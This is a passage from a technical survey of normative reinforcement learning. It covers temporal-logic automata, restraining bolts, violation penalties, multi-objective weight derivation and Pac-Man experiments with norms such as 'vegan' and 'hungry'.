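|S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N

Ten norms, each with a three-state automaton, would multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The size of a single automaton can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of its formula. Neufeld and colleagues argued in 2025 that this worst case matters little for most norms, because their formulas contain few nested temporal operators. Many combinations of states are also unreachable, so a learner never visits them.

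### Suspending a norm at a cost

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) used automata to plan under norms that an agent cannot always obey. They expressed each norm as an LTL formula and weighted it by importance. Because they worked with infinite traces, they needed Rabin automata, which accept a trace depending on which states it visits infinitely often.

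If no behaviour satisfies all the formulas, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them, and the planner has no basis for choosing. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore allow the agent to suspend any norm for a step. The norm's automaton then stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for a policy that satisfies the formulas, apart from these suspensions, with the lowest expected discounted penalty.

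The method was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.99. The norms had weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who were talking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. In one scenario, there was broken glass on the floor of a room that a person might enter. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. Ignoring it for even one step would carry an expected penalty of about 5,001, because the person had a 12.5% chance of coming in. The robot therefore vacuumed up the glass.

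In another scenario, the robot could warn the person, who might be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting the call was about 4, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever was 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The robot gave the warning and never cleaned up. Discounting caps the penalty for permanent neglect at 100, so with these weights no mess can last long enough to justify the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

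The method requires the environment's transition probabilities in advance, so it plans rather than learns. The agent also chooses at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm, so with ten norms, each ordinary action can be paired with 1,024 combinations of these choices.

### The restraining bolt

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) applied automata to agents that learn without knowing the transition probabilities. A restraining bolt, named after a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do, is a set of pairs (φ, r), where φ is a formula in LTLf or a more expressive related logic and r is a reward. Whenever the agent's trace so far satisfies φ, the agent receives r in addition to its task rewards.

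The restraining bolt has its own sensors. In one example, a robot serving snacks and drinks at a party can detect its own position and the locations of people and items, but not who anyone is or what they have already received. The bolt detects each guest's identity, age and received items. Its specification requires the robot to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. From the bolt, the robot receives only the rewards and the state of the automaton. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, later described the automaton's state as a single extra integer in the agent's state.

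After about a minute of simulation with two guests, the robot learned a policy that satisfied the specification. The guests sat in known, fixed places, which probably mattered a good deal because the robot could learn to bring a soft drink to a particular seat without detecting that a child was sitting there. If guests changed seats between parties, the robot could not work out where the child was from its sensors or from a record of completed deliveries.

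This also exposes a gap in the proof that the agent's own features and the automaton's state are enough to learn an optimal policy. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the bolt's current readings out of the transition probabilities because the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next readings. But the next readings may depend on the current ones. For example, if only the bolt can detect whether the till is open, a robot standing there with an unpaid battery gets the same input whether the till is open or closed, although it can pay only when the till is open. The result therefore needs the assumption that such hidden facts make no difference once the agent's features and the automaton's state are known.

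The separation makes bolts reusable. In the video game Breakout, De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two agents, one that could only bounce a ball and one that could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to clear the columns from left to right, as the bolt specified. The experiments provide little evidence of how reliably this works, because the researchers set the time limit for each problem so that training would always find a policy consistent with the specification. They do not guarantee compliance during or after training, since a bolt may specify something the agent cannot do.

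A bolt is reusable in a different sense from the abstract policies of Tomic and colleagues. If the goods change from the battery to the drill, a designer can redefine the label "pick" and keep the formula and its automaton. The robot still has to learn a new route, because only its memory is abstract.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

In De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments, an episode ended once the agent satisfied the formula, so the agent could not collect the reward repeatedly. Conditional norms cause trouble because an agent complies with them from the start. For example, a robot that has picked nothing up has not broken the rule about paying. Formally, □(β → α), "whenever β holds, α holds", is true of every trace in which β never holds.

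Suppose the robot gets 0.1 for every step at which its visit so far complies, and 1 for leaving with the battery. With a discount factor of 0.99, the honest purchase in the earlier example, which took 30 steps, would earn about 2.7 for compliance and 0.74 for the battery, or 3.4 in total. A robot that keeps complying but never leaves would collect 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, so the best policy is to stand in the aisle forever.

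A smaller reward barely helps. If the reward per step is above about 0.0101, the robot does better by loitering than by leaving. If it is below about 0.0091, the robot does better by stealing the battery in 20 steps than by buying it in 30. The designer would have to choose a reward within this narrow range, which depends on the discount factor and the layout of the shop.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which no suitable reward for compliance exists. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers to market, and a norm forbids it to take wood. On the way, bandits attack, and the merchant can fight them or keep trying to escape, which never works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward per compliant step must exceed about 103 to stop the merchant from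 taking wood, but above about 60 the merchant prefers to keep trying to escape, collecting the reward for not taking wood at each step. In the paper's experiments, agents did get stuck in such cycles. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues described this tendency as procrastination.

The normative restraining bolt solves this by using formulas that each describe a violation and carry a negative reward. A robot that stands in the aisle then earns nothing. In the shop, the penalty only has to exceed the threshold calculated earlier, with no upper limit as long as the robot can avoid violations with certainty.

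### Violations in place of obligations

The reversal also fits what temporal logic can express. A formula describes what happens in a trace, whereas an obligation can hold whether or not the agent fulfils it. If "the robot ought to pay" meant □(pick → (pay R ¬exit)), it would be false of every visit in which the robot stole something, even though those are the visits in which the obligation matters. A formula can express "the robot left without paying", and the penalty attached to that behaviour makes the specification normative. Neufeld and colleagues trace this approach to the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as something whose non-fulfilment necessarily results in a sanction.

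Researchers disagree about how serious the limitation is. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, constructed a paradox from obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations to argue that LTL might be unsuitable for real-life norms. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the paradox comes from translating "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". That translation is certainly poor, since a permission to take a free sample would mean that the robot eventually takes one. Their reply defends using LTL to specify norms, which is compatible with the view that no formula is itself an obligation.

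Contrary-to-duty obligations show why each norm also needs its own formula. If a designer combines "pay before leaving" and "if you leave without paying, come back and pay" in one specification of compliance, the second part has no effect because, as with a hard constraint, the robot has already failed the whole specification by leaving without paying. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had identified this problem in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). With separate violation formulas, the robot incurs one penalty for leaving and can still avoid another by returning to pay.

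### Formulas for different norms

Neufeld and colleagues give violation formulas for three types of obligation and an exception formula for permissions. In the table, β is the condition that triggers a norm, α is what the agent ought to do or maintain, and δ is a deadline. The shop examples are invented.

| Norm | General formula | Shop example | Formula for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate obligation | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | Wait when a customer is in the way | ◇(blocked ∧ ¬wait) |
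| Maintenance obligation | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Keep goods sealed from picking them up until paying | ◇(pick ∧ (¬pay U ¬sealed)) |
| Achievement obligation | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | Pay between picking up goods and exiting | ◇(pick ∧ (¬pay U exit)) |
| Permission, as an exception to a prohibition of α | ◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂) | Packaging in the shop must stay closed, but testers may be opened | ◇(open ∧ in shop ∧ tester) |

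In the last row, β₁ is the condition of the general prohibition and β₂ is the extra condition for the exception. The exception carries a positive reward of the same size as the penalty. When the robot opens a tester, it receives the penalty and the reward at once, and they cancel out.

This cancellation is risky if a designer extends it to norms with deadlines. Suppose a payment norm has an exception for free samples, written as ◇(pick ∧ sample ∧ (¬pay U exit)). If a robot takes a sample and a battery and leaves without paying, the reward for the sample cancels the equal penalty for stealing the battery. Restricting the original trigger to goods that are not samples would be safer. Neufeld and colleagues define exceptions only for immediate norms, which do not have this problem.

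A violation formula also stays true once it becomes true, because "eventually" covers the whole trace. The agent would therefore receive the penalty at every later step, and a second violation would make no difference. To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. For immediate and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can violate it again.

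Resets make the state space grow less because no automaton stays in its violated state. With resets, the payment automaton only doubles the number of states, and an automaton for an immediate obligation adds none, because the current labels alone determine whether the agent violates the obligation.

But resetting also deletes information. A robot that leaves without paying goes back to Clear, so its automaton no longer records the debt. If it ought to come back and pay before the shop closes, this requires a second formula:

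◇(pick ∧ (¬pay U (exit ∧ (¬pay U close))))

Its automaton has an extra state for "outside and unpaid", and stays in that state when the first automaton resets. The robot can learn to return to the shop if the episode continues after it leaves and the second penalty is larger than the reward it loses by making the trip.

### The travelling merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested normative restraining bolts on a larger map from the merchant game. The merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market on the other side. In dangerous areas, it can stop an attack by fighting or unloading its goods. Without norms, it learned to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits. With Q-learning and 5,000 training episodes for each set of norms, it learned the following behaviour.

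| Norms | Rewards for violations and exceptions | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, unload | −5 for entering, −120 for not unloading | Unloads in the first area, which it cannot avoid, and goes around the second |
| Do not take wood, except when carrying none | −100 for taking wood, +100 for the exception | Takes wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | −50 for being late | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

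The first row is a contrary-to-duty case that depends on the resets. Neufeld and colleagues point out that without the resets, the merchant would not have avoided the second area, because after entering the first it would have incurred the penalty either way. The duty to unload concerns an action rather than a place, so they also changed the bolt to let the automata read the agent's actions as well as state labels.

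The merchant is a better test of restraint than Robby's shop, because all three sets of norms make it give up profit. The evidence is still limited, since Neufeld and colleagues show one route for each set of norms on a small map, without repeated runs or counts of violations during training.

They also chose the penalties by trial and error, and the individual numbers are hard to interpret. A penalty of 5 kept the merchant out of an area that led to more resources, but probably not by itself. Once inside, the merchant would have had to give up its goods or incur the penalty of 120, so the second norm helped to enforce the first.

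## Setting penalties when norms conflict, 2021–2026

A robot can keep violating a norm even when an automaton detects every violation, because it may gain more from the violation than it loses through the penalty. Suppose two routes lead out of a shop. A shortcut through the stockroom, where customers ought not to go, has a return of 1, and the permitted route has a return of 0.8. The robot learns to comply only if the penalty exceeds 0.2, the difference between the two returns.

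When a robot has only two routes and one norm to follow, a designer can find the penalty threshold by subtraction. But most tasks allow a vast number of policies, and a penalty large enough to enforce one norm may lead the robot to break another. Since 2021, researchers have developed ways to calculate penalties instead of guessing them.

### One reward for each norm

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards for different aims separate. At each step, the agent receives a list of numbers, with one entry for the task and one for each norm. In the shop, the shortcut has the value (1, −1), for a task return of 1 and one violation, and the permitted route has the value (0.8, 0). Weights turn each list back into a single number. If the task has a weight of 1 and the norm a weight of w, the shortcut is worth 1 − w. The weight is therefore the size of the penalty, and a program can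 compare the two routes before anyone has chosen it:

w > (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0) = 0.2

The penalty weight must exceed the task return gained by violating the norm, divided by the number of violations that compliance avoids, so ruling out a rarer violation takes a larger penalty. If a robot on the shortcut strayed into the stockroom on only one visit in ten, the denominator would be 0.1 and the weight would have to exceed 2.

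*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proved that a large enough weight on the ethical objective exists whenever some policy does as well as possible on that whole objective. Raising the weight eventually makes each policy that falls short worse than one that does not. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest weight needed for any of them is enough for all. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* applies this result to a single reward for compliance with a whole set of norms.

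Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the ethical objective into penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts. In their example, an agent finds garbage blocking its way. It can throw the garbage at another agent, clear the way without hitting anyone, or take the garbage to a bin, which is slower but praiseworthy. The table gives the values of the three policies from the starting position.

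| Policy | Task | Norm | Praiseworthy acts | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Hits nobody, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Each threshold is the task return the agent loses by complying, divided by the penalty it avoids or the reward it earns. Not throwing the garbage lowers task return by 2.40 and avoids a penalty of 10, which gives a threshold of 0.24. Using the bin lowers task return by another 1.68 and earns 2.4, which gives 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin. A designer who wanted only compliance with the prohibition could have set the weight just above 0.24.

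### Finding the smallest weights

To calculate the weights in a larger environment, a program needs the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights, called the convex hull. Suppose the shop has a third route with a return of 0.85, on which the robot enters the stockroom on half its visits. Its weighted value is 0.85 − 0.5w. At a weight of 0.2, this route is worth 0.75 and the other two are worth 0.8. The shortcut is best at lower weights and the permitted route is best at higher ones, so the third route is never optimal and is not on the hull.

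*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that no search over fixed penalty weights can produce every compromise between a task and a norm. This limit does no harm if the designer wants full compliance.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the relevant part of the hull with convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state-action pair and repeatedly updates it from the values of the possible next states. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the convex hull version stores a set of value lists instead. Each update gathers the lists for all actions in each possible next state and weights them by the probability of reaching that state. The algorithm then discounts the results as usual, adds the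 immediate rewards, and discards any list that is not best under any choice of weights.

Once the hull is complete, the program selects the most compliant policy on it and looks for the smallest weights that make this policy better than every other by a small margin. The margin is needed because at a weight of exactly 0.2 the two original routes would tie and the robot might take either.

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to several ranked values. They proved that in a finite environment, suitable weights can reproduce any strict ranking, and found the smallest such weights by linear programming, a technique for minimising a sum under linear constraints. In the test, a car had to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy ground. The hull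 contained 14 policies. With the derived weights, the car learned to avoid both pedestrians and bumpy ground, and its task return fell from 10 to 6.

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) add that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) claim a similar guarantee for several agents that learn together.

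Providing this guarantee can take hours of computation. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the method on artificial grids in which each added objective also adds a dimension. It took about six seconds with four objectives and 2,401 states, and almost five hours with seven objectives and 823,543 states. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives, 13 took more than ten hours. Computing the convex hull took up nearly all of this time. A designer who only reorders the values can reuse the hull and get new weights in a fraction of a second.

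Convex hull value iteration also requires known transition probabilities. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that it is a planning method, although many people wrongly describe it as a learning method. A designer who can run it has enough information to compute the compliant policy directly, so the guarantee is available mainly in environments where the robot does not strictly need to learn by trial and error.

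### Norms in order of rank

Neufeld and colleagues applied this method to restraining bolts in 2025. In their ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms, and a program derives the penalties. Each norm has its own reward of −1 whenever its automaton detects a violation and 0 otherwise. A policy's value for a norm is therefore the negative of the expected number of violations, with later violations counting less.

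Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, no other policy has a better value for any of the norms. They prove two theorems about such policies:

- A maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm. This follows almost directly from the rewards, since maximising a sum of −1s means collecting as few of them as possible.
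- A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. The agent can simply take that action in each state.

In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article for general readers, the researchers say their method guarantees that an agent that behaves optimally violates the norms as little as possible. The theorem is weaker because it discounts later violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps later count as about 0.7 in total. If the agent had to choose between them, a maximally compliant policy would commit the two later violations.

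The condition about actions fails when norms conflict. Suppose the robot ought to pay before the shop closes and ought to stay out of a wet aisle, but the only way to the till is through that aisle. At the entrance to the aisle, going in is best for the first norm and staying out is best for the second, so no policy can minimise violations of both.

Ranking the norms resolves the conflict. If paying on time ranks above staying out of the wet aisle, the program keeps only the policies with the fewest late payments. Among these, it keeps those that enter the wet aisle least, then chooses between any that remain by task reward. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, and that every policy optimal under the derived penalties follows the ranking.

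### Derived penalties for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues returned to the travelling merchant from their 2024 experiments. Their program derived the following penalties.

| Norms | Penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked higher); stay out of dangerous areas | 15.5 for being late, 57.5 for entering | Crosses the first dangerous area, goes around the second |
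| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, unload | 2.9 for entering, 67.7 for not unloading | Unloads in the first area, goes around the second |
| Do not take wood, except when carrying none and after 15 steps | 88.1 for taking wood, cancelled by the exception | Leaves the first tree alone, takes wood once from the second |

The norms conflict in the first case because every path to the market leads through a dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circles near its home until the episode ends. With the ranked pair of norms, it commits one violation to reach the market in time, but still gives up the extra resources beyond the second dangerous area.

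The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty here. The derived penalties depend on how much the merchant gains by breaking a norm and do not measure how important the norm is. Since the merchant earns money at the market anyway, a small penalty for lateness is probably enough to get it there. If prices at the market fell, the same penalties might no longer enforce the ranking, and the designer would have to recalculate them.

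In the second case, the ranking makes no difference because the merchant can obey the duty to unload even after it has entered a dangerous area. The designers had to force the merchant to move towards the market because it would otherwise have stayed near home. The derived penalties are a little over half the size of those Neufeld and colleagues chose by hand in 2024, but the merchant behaves the same way.

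The third case tests a norm that changes after training. The permission to take wood has no effect for the first 15 steps, so the merchant passes the first tree and takes wood from the second. Because the agent learns separate Q-values for each norm, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0 and restore it later. This may require new weights for the remaining norms, but not a new convex hull.

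It is less clear how well switching works in general. The formula from Neufeld and colleagues uses stored Q-values for the policy the agent learned under the original norms. Suppose a shop suspends the norm about the stockroom, and the shortcut takes ten steps. The stored value of the first step may be based on the robot turning back afterwards, as it would under the old policy. The robot could then ignore the shortcut even though nothing forbids it. The theorems cover a fixed set of norms, and the case study tests only one change on one map.

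Deriving the penalties for the first case, which had two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In theory, the hull can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state.

### When a violation is always possible

Strict ranking has some problems that more memory would not solve. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues, in a different team, gave the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Under a strict ranking, the car never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying put carries none. This holds however small the risk or important the trip.

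Suppose a trip is worth 1 and one trip in a million ends in a collision. By the threshold formula, the penalty for a collision must exceed a million to enforce the strict ranking. The theorem guarantees that a finite penalty exists, but hardly anyone would want the resulting policy.

Even if the car has to drive, the same difficulty affects lower-ranked norms. A policy that raises the risk of a collision from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1.01 in 1,000,000 ranks below the original policy, even if it ends all speeding and illegal parking. Lower-ranked norms only break exact ties, which are rare when chance affects the outcome.

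*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes an earlier remedy called slack, which lets the agent give up a limited amount of the main objective in return for gains elsewhere. The 2026 team instead scores each policy by a weighted sum:

score = (average game score / highest possible game score) + Σ bᵏ × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum covers all the norms, and k is each norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Norms may share a rank. The number b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. If b is 1, all norms count equally, and if b is large enough, the sum reproduces a strict ranking. If b is 10, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a norm of rank 1 has a weight of 10, so one percentage point of compliance with the more important norm counts as much as ten with the other.

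### Searching for penalties

In place of the convex hull, the 2026 team used a search procedure that people normally use to tune the settings of a learning algorithm. It works as follows:

1. The program chooses a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm.
2. It trains five policies with these penalties and tests each one in 1,000 games.
3. It scores the result by the weighted sum, with b set to 10.
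4. It uses the scores so far to choose more promising penalties for the next trial, up to 100 trials for each set of norms.

The program needs no transition probabilities, so it also works where an agent can learn only by trial and error, but it takes a lot of computing time. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core. At that length, 100 trials with five policies each would take roughly 2,500 core-hours. On the merchant's map, the merchant learned the same policy as with the 2025 method, although the search found different penalties because it does not look for the smallest ones.

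The weighted sum already implies a penalty for each norm. In the team's main test, the video game Pac-Man, the highest possible score is 1,795 points and the player can eat ghosts up to four times. If a norm of rank 1 forbids eating them, each ghost eaten lowers the sum by 10/4, equivalent to about 4,490 game points. Leaving discounting aside, a perfect learner with this penalty would maximise the sum without any search. The search, which settled on a penalty of 1,637, adds a test of which penalties a neural network learns well from. For a norm of rank 2 that the player can break once per game, the implied penalty would be 179,500, far above the range the team searched.

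Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) had already proposed another way to set weights for a neural network. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and interactively adjusts the agent to match given preferences. But it learns its rewards from demonstrations, so it has no explicit norms whose violations an automaton could count.

### The Pac-Man experiments

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. The team used a maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. The player earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point with every step. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and deducts 500 points, but for a while after eating a power pellet, the player can eat ghosts for 200 points each.

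The norms are artificial, but they compete with the reward and with each other:

- **Vegan:** the player ought not to eat ghosts.
- **Vegetarian:** the same prohibition applies, but the player may eat the blue ghost.
- **Hungry:** the player ought to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This norm ranks above the other prohibitions.
- **Penalty:** if the player eats a ghost, it ought to stop for one turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

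The team trained agents with deep Q-networks (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Tomic and colleagues used in the shop. Each network received 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, plus the current states of the automata. The table gives averages over 20 separately trained policies, with 10,000 games per policy, using the penalties from the search.

| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Game score |
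|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | Vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | Vegan 3.64, hungry 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | Hungry 0.41, vegan 0.09 | 18% | 344 |
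| Hungry and vegan | PPO | Hungry 0.04, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | Hungry 0.17, vegetarian 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | Hungry 0.05, vegetarian 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | Hungry 0.12, vegan 0.86, penalty 0 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | Hungry 0.03, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agents scored much less than the agents without norms, but most of the loss was unavoidable. Eating ghosts accounts for up to 800 of the 1,795 points, so a vegan player can get at most 995. The vegan agents' average of 869 is good given that limit, and they won more games than the agents without norms. They also committed fewer violations than two earlier methods that plan with an abstract model of the game, which averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations in published results. With the exception for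 blue ghosts, the comparison was mixed.

PPO made little use of this exception. It ate the blue ghost 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 times for DQN, which explains most of the difference in score. This broke no norm, because the exception allowed PPO to eat the ghost but did not require it to. The team suspects that the features PPO received made it hard to tell the ghosts apart.

When the player ought to be both hungry and vegan, it has to eat exactly one ghost to respect the ranking. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost but broke the hungry norm anyway. These percentages are more informative than the average because, as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* explains, average violation counts cannot show whether an agent is pursuing a goal in each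 episode or only on average. One violation in each of ten games gives the same average as ten violations in one game and none in the other nine, and fixed penalties treat the two cases alike, ignoring discounting.

DQN failed at this pair of norms. It broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half, it did neither, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. Some of these games may have ended in an early collision, but a player can also satisfy both norms by keeping its score below 100. The paper does not report how these games ended.

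Adding the penalty norm reduced DQN's hungry violations from 41% to 12% of games, although the new norm only increases the penalty for eating a ghost. The penalties also differed because the team ran a separate search for each set of norms. A training problem is therefore a more likely explanation than the norms themselves.

For the hungry and vegetarian norms, the search also missed a better set of penalties, which reduced DQN's violations to 0.08 and 0.05 per game but lowered its score by about 40 points. This result is clearly better by the weighted sum with b set to 10. Five policies per trial may be too few to rank penalties reliably when training runs differ so much.

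The same pair of norms shows the benefit of a weaker ranking. When the team raised b in its projections, compliance with the hungry norm improved only slightly while violations of the vegetarian norm rose considerably, a trade-off that a strict ranking would have allowed.

The team also trained DQN on images of the game and still supplied the automaton states separately. The agents learned the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game, but they broke the vegetarian norm about twice as often as agents trained on features, because the two ghosts turn similar pale colours when the player can eat them. Training failed when the hungry norm conflicted with the vegan one. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, and the network did not learn to connect it with the missed opportunity.

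### Guarantees lost in scaling up

The 2025 theorems concern optimal policies. A table of Q-values can converge to an optimal policy in a small environment, but a neural network is not guaranteed to. Even if the 2026 team had used provably sufficient penalties, DQN could still have learned a policy that breaks the norms, as its results with the hungry and vegan norms illustrate.

There is also no proof that the penalties found by the search suffice. They scored best among the samples, but the best policy overall may require penalties the program never tried. Giving up the strict ranking was a deliberate choice, but it means the designer has to choose b and accept that the agent will sometimes break an important norm to comply better with others.

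Standard software for deep reinforcement learning is designed for a single reward, so the team added all the penalties to the task reward and trained one network on the total. Because that network does not keep separate values for each norm, the team can no longer switch norms off after training in the same way, and changing the norms requires retraining.

The automata still detect violations exactly, provided the labels are correct. In Pac-Man, the program reads the labels directly from the game, so they always record accurately whether the player has eaten a ghost and which one. If a robot had to recognise such events from camera images, a wrong label could trigger an undeserved penalty or hide a violation, and the violation counts would contain the same errors.

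## Learning norms and categories from observed behaviour, 2010–2026

In the systems described so far, a person wrote the norms and chose the categories in them. This takes time, and people often follow rules they have never put into words. An agent might instead work out the norms from its own experience, or by watching others.

Hosseini (2010), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Dynamic Norm Generation*, proposed an early method of this kind based on Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how the environment may work and updates it after every step. For each action in each state, it counts how often a given result did and did not follow. In a new environment, the agent adds to its old counts, so its past experience acts as a prior.

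The agent treats its counts as reliable, and saves them, only when it has visited more than 90% of the states and its total reward for the latest episode is close to the average for the previous five. The allowed gap between the latest reward and that average shrinks as the agent explores more.

Hosseini tested this in a maze with 98 reachable squares, averaging over 10 runs. After a 20% change to the maze, an agent with saved counts did significantly better early in learning than one without them (p = 0.027). After a 50% change that also moved the goal, the agent with saved counts did badly at first because it had to unlearn its old beliefs. It still found the best policy after about five episodes, and its average performance was again significantly better (p = 0.022).

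Hosseini calls the saved counts "behavioral norms", but they describe what tends to happen rather than what ought to happen. If the reward in a shop does not depend on payment, the robot will learn that leaving without paying works well, and it will treat this as a norm in the next shop. Each count is also tied to a particular square of the maze, so the counts help only if the new maze resembles the old one.

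### Inferring rewards or inferring rules

An agent can learn things from watching people follow norms that it can't learn from the task reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program receives demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. An agent then trains on that reward. Scheutz and Little describe a formulation that seeks the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrator's expected return and that of any other policy. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and a later version uses maximum entropy to choose among them.

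The choice of explanation matters when circumstances change. Suppose every customer takes a battery, pays and leaves. Either a bonus for paying or a penalty for leaving with unpaid goods would explain this behaviour. A robot trained on the bonus might pay even when it has taken nothing, while one trained on the penalty would leave without paying.

The alternative to learning a reward function is to infer explicit rules. Scheutz and Little argue that an agent can cite such rules to justify what it did, even when two norms conflict. A learned reward function only ranks some actions above others. If a robot walks through a wet aisle to pay before closing time, the reward function may not show that it broke one norm to keep another. However, someone usually has to supply the vocabulary for explicit rules.

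### What watching customers leaves open

Suppose the robot watches a hundred customers, and each one takes a battery and pays for it. All the rules in the table below fit these observations, but they give different results in other cases.

| Possible rule | Taking a drill | Taking a free leaflet | Leaving with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for batteries | No payment needed | No payment needed | Allowed |
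| Pay for goods | Payment needed | No payment needed | Allowed |
| Pay for everything you pick up in the building | Payment needed | Payment needed | Allowed |
| Pay on every visit | Payment needed | Payment needed | Not allowed |

Another hundred battery purchases would not help. If the robot can assume that everyone complies, a customer who takes a leaflet without paying eliminates the last two rules. A customer who pays for a drill makes the first rule less likely, although the payment alone does not prove that the shop required it. In a review of norm-mining methods, Alcaraz raises the related problem that learning by observation may miss prohibitions that everyone obeys, because there are no violations to detect.

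Corrections narrow down the possible norms faster. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that lets people tell a robot what it may do with particular objects. A program then looks for a rule that covers the forbidden cases and as few of the allowed ones as possible. In one demonstration, a person forbade the robot to pick up three owned objects and allowed it to pick up an unowned one. The program inferred that the robot should not pick up anything that has an owner. Without the allowed example, a rule against picking up any object would have fitted just as well.

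In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the learned rules were 99.5% accurate when the program had the permissions for every block, and 78.7% accurate when it had a quarter of them. Assuming that everything is allowed was 58.3% accurate. With few examples, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, because many different rules can fit a small set of cases.

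### From single squares to general duties

Scheutz and Little's program learns only from agents that comply. It resolves the ambiguity by being as restrictive as possible:

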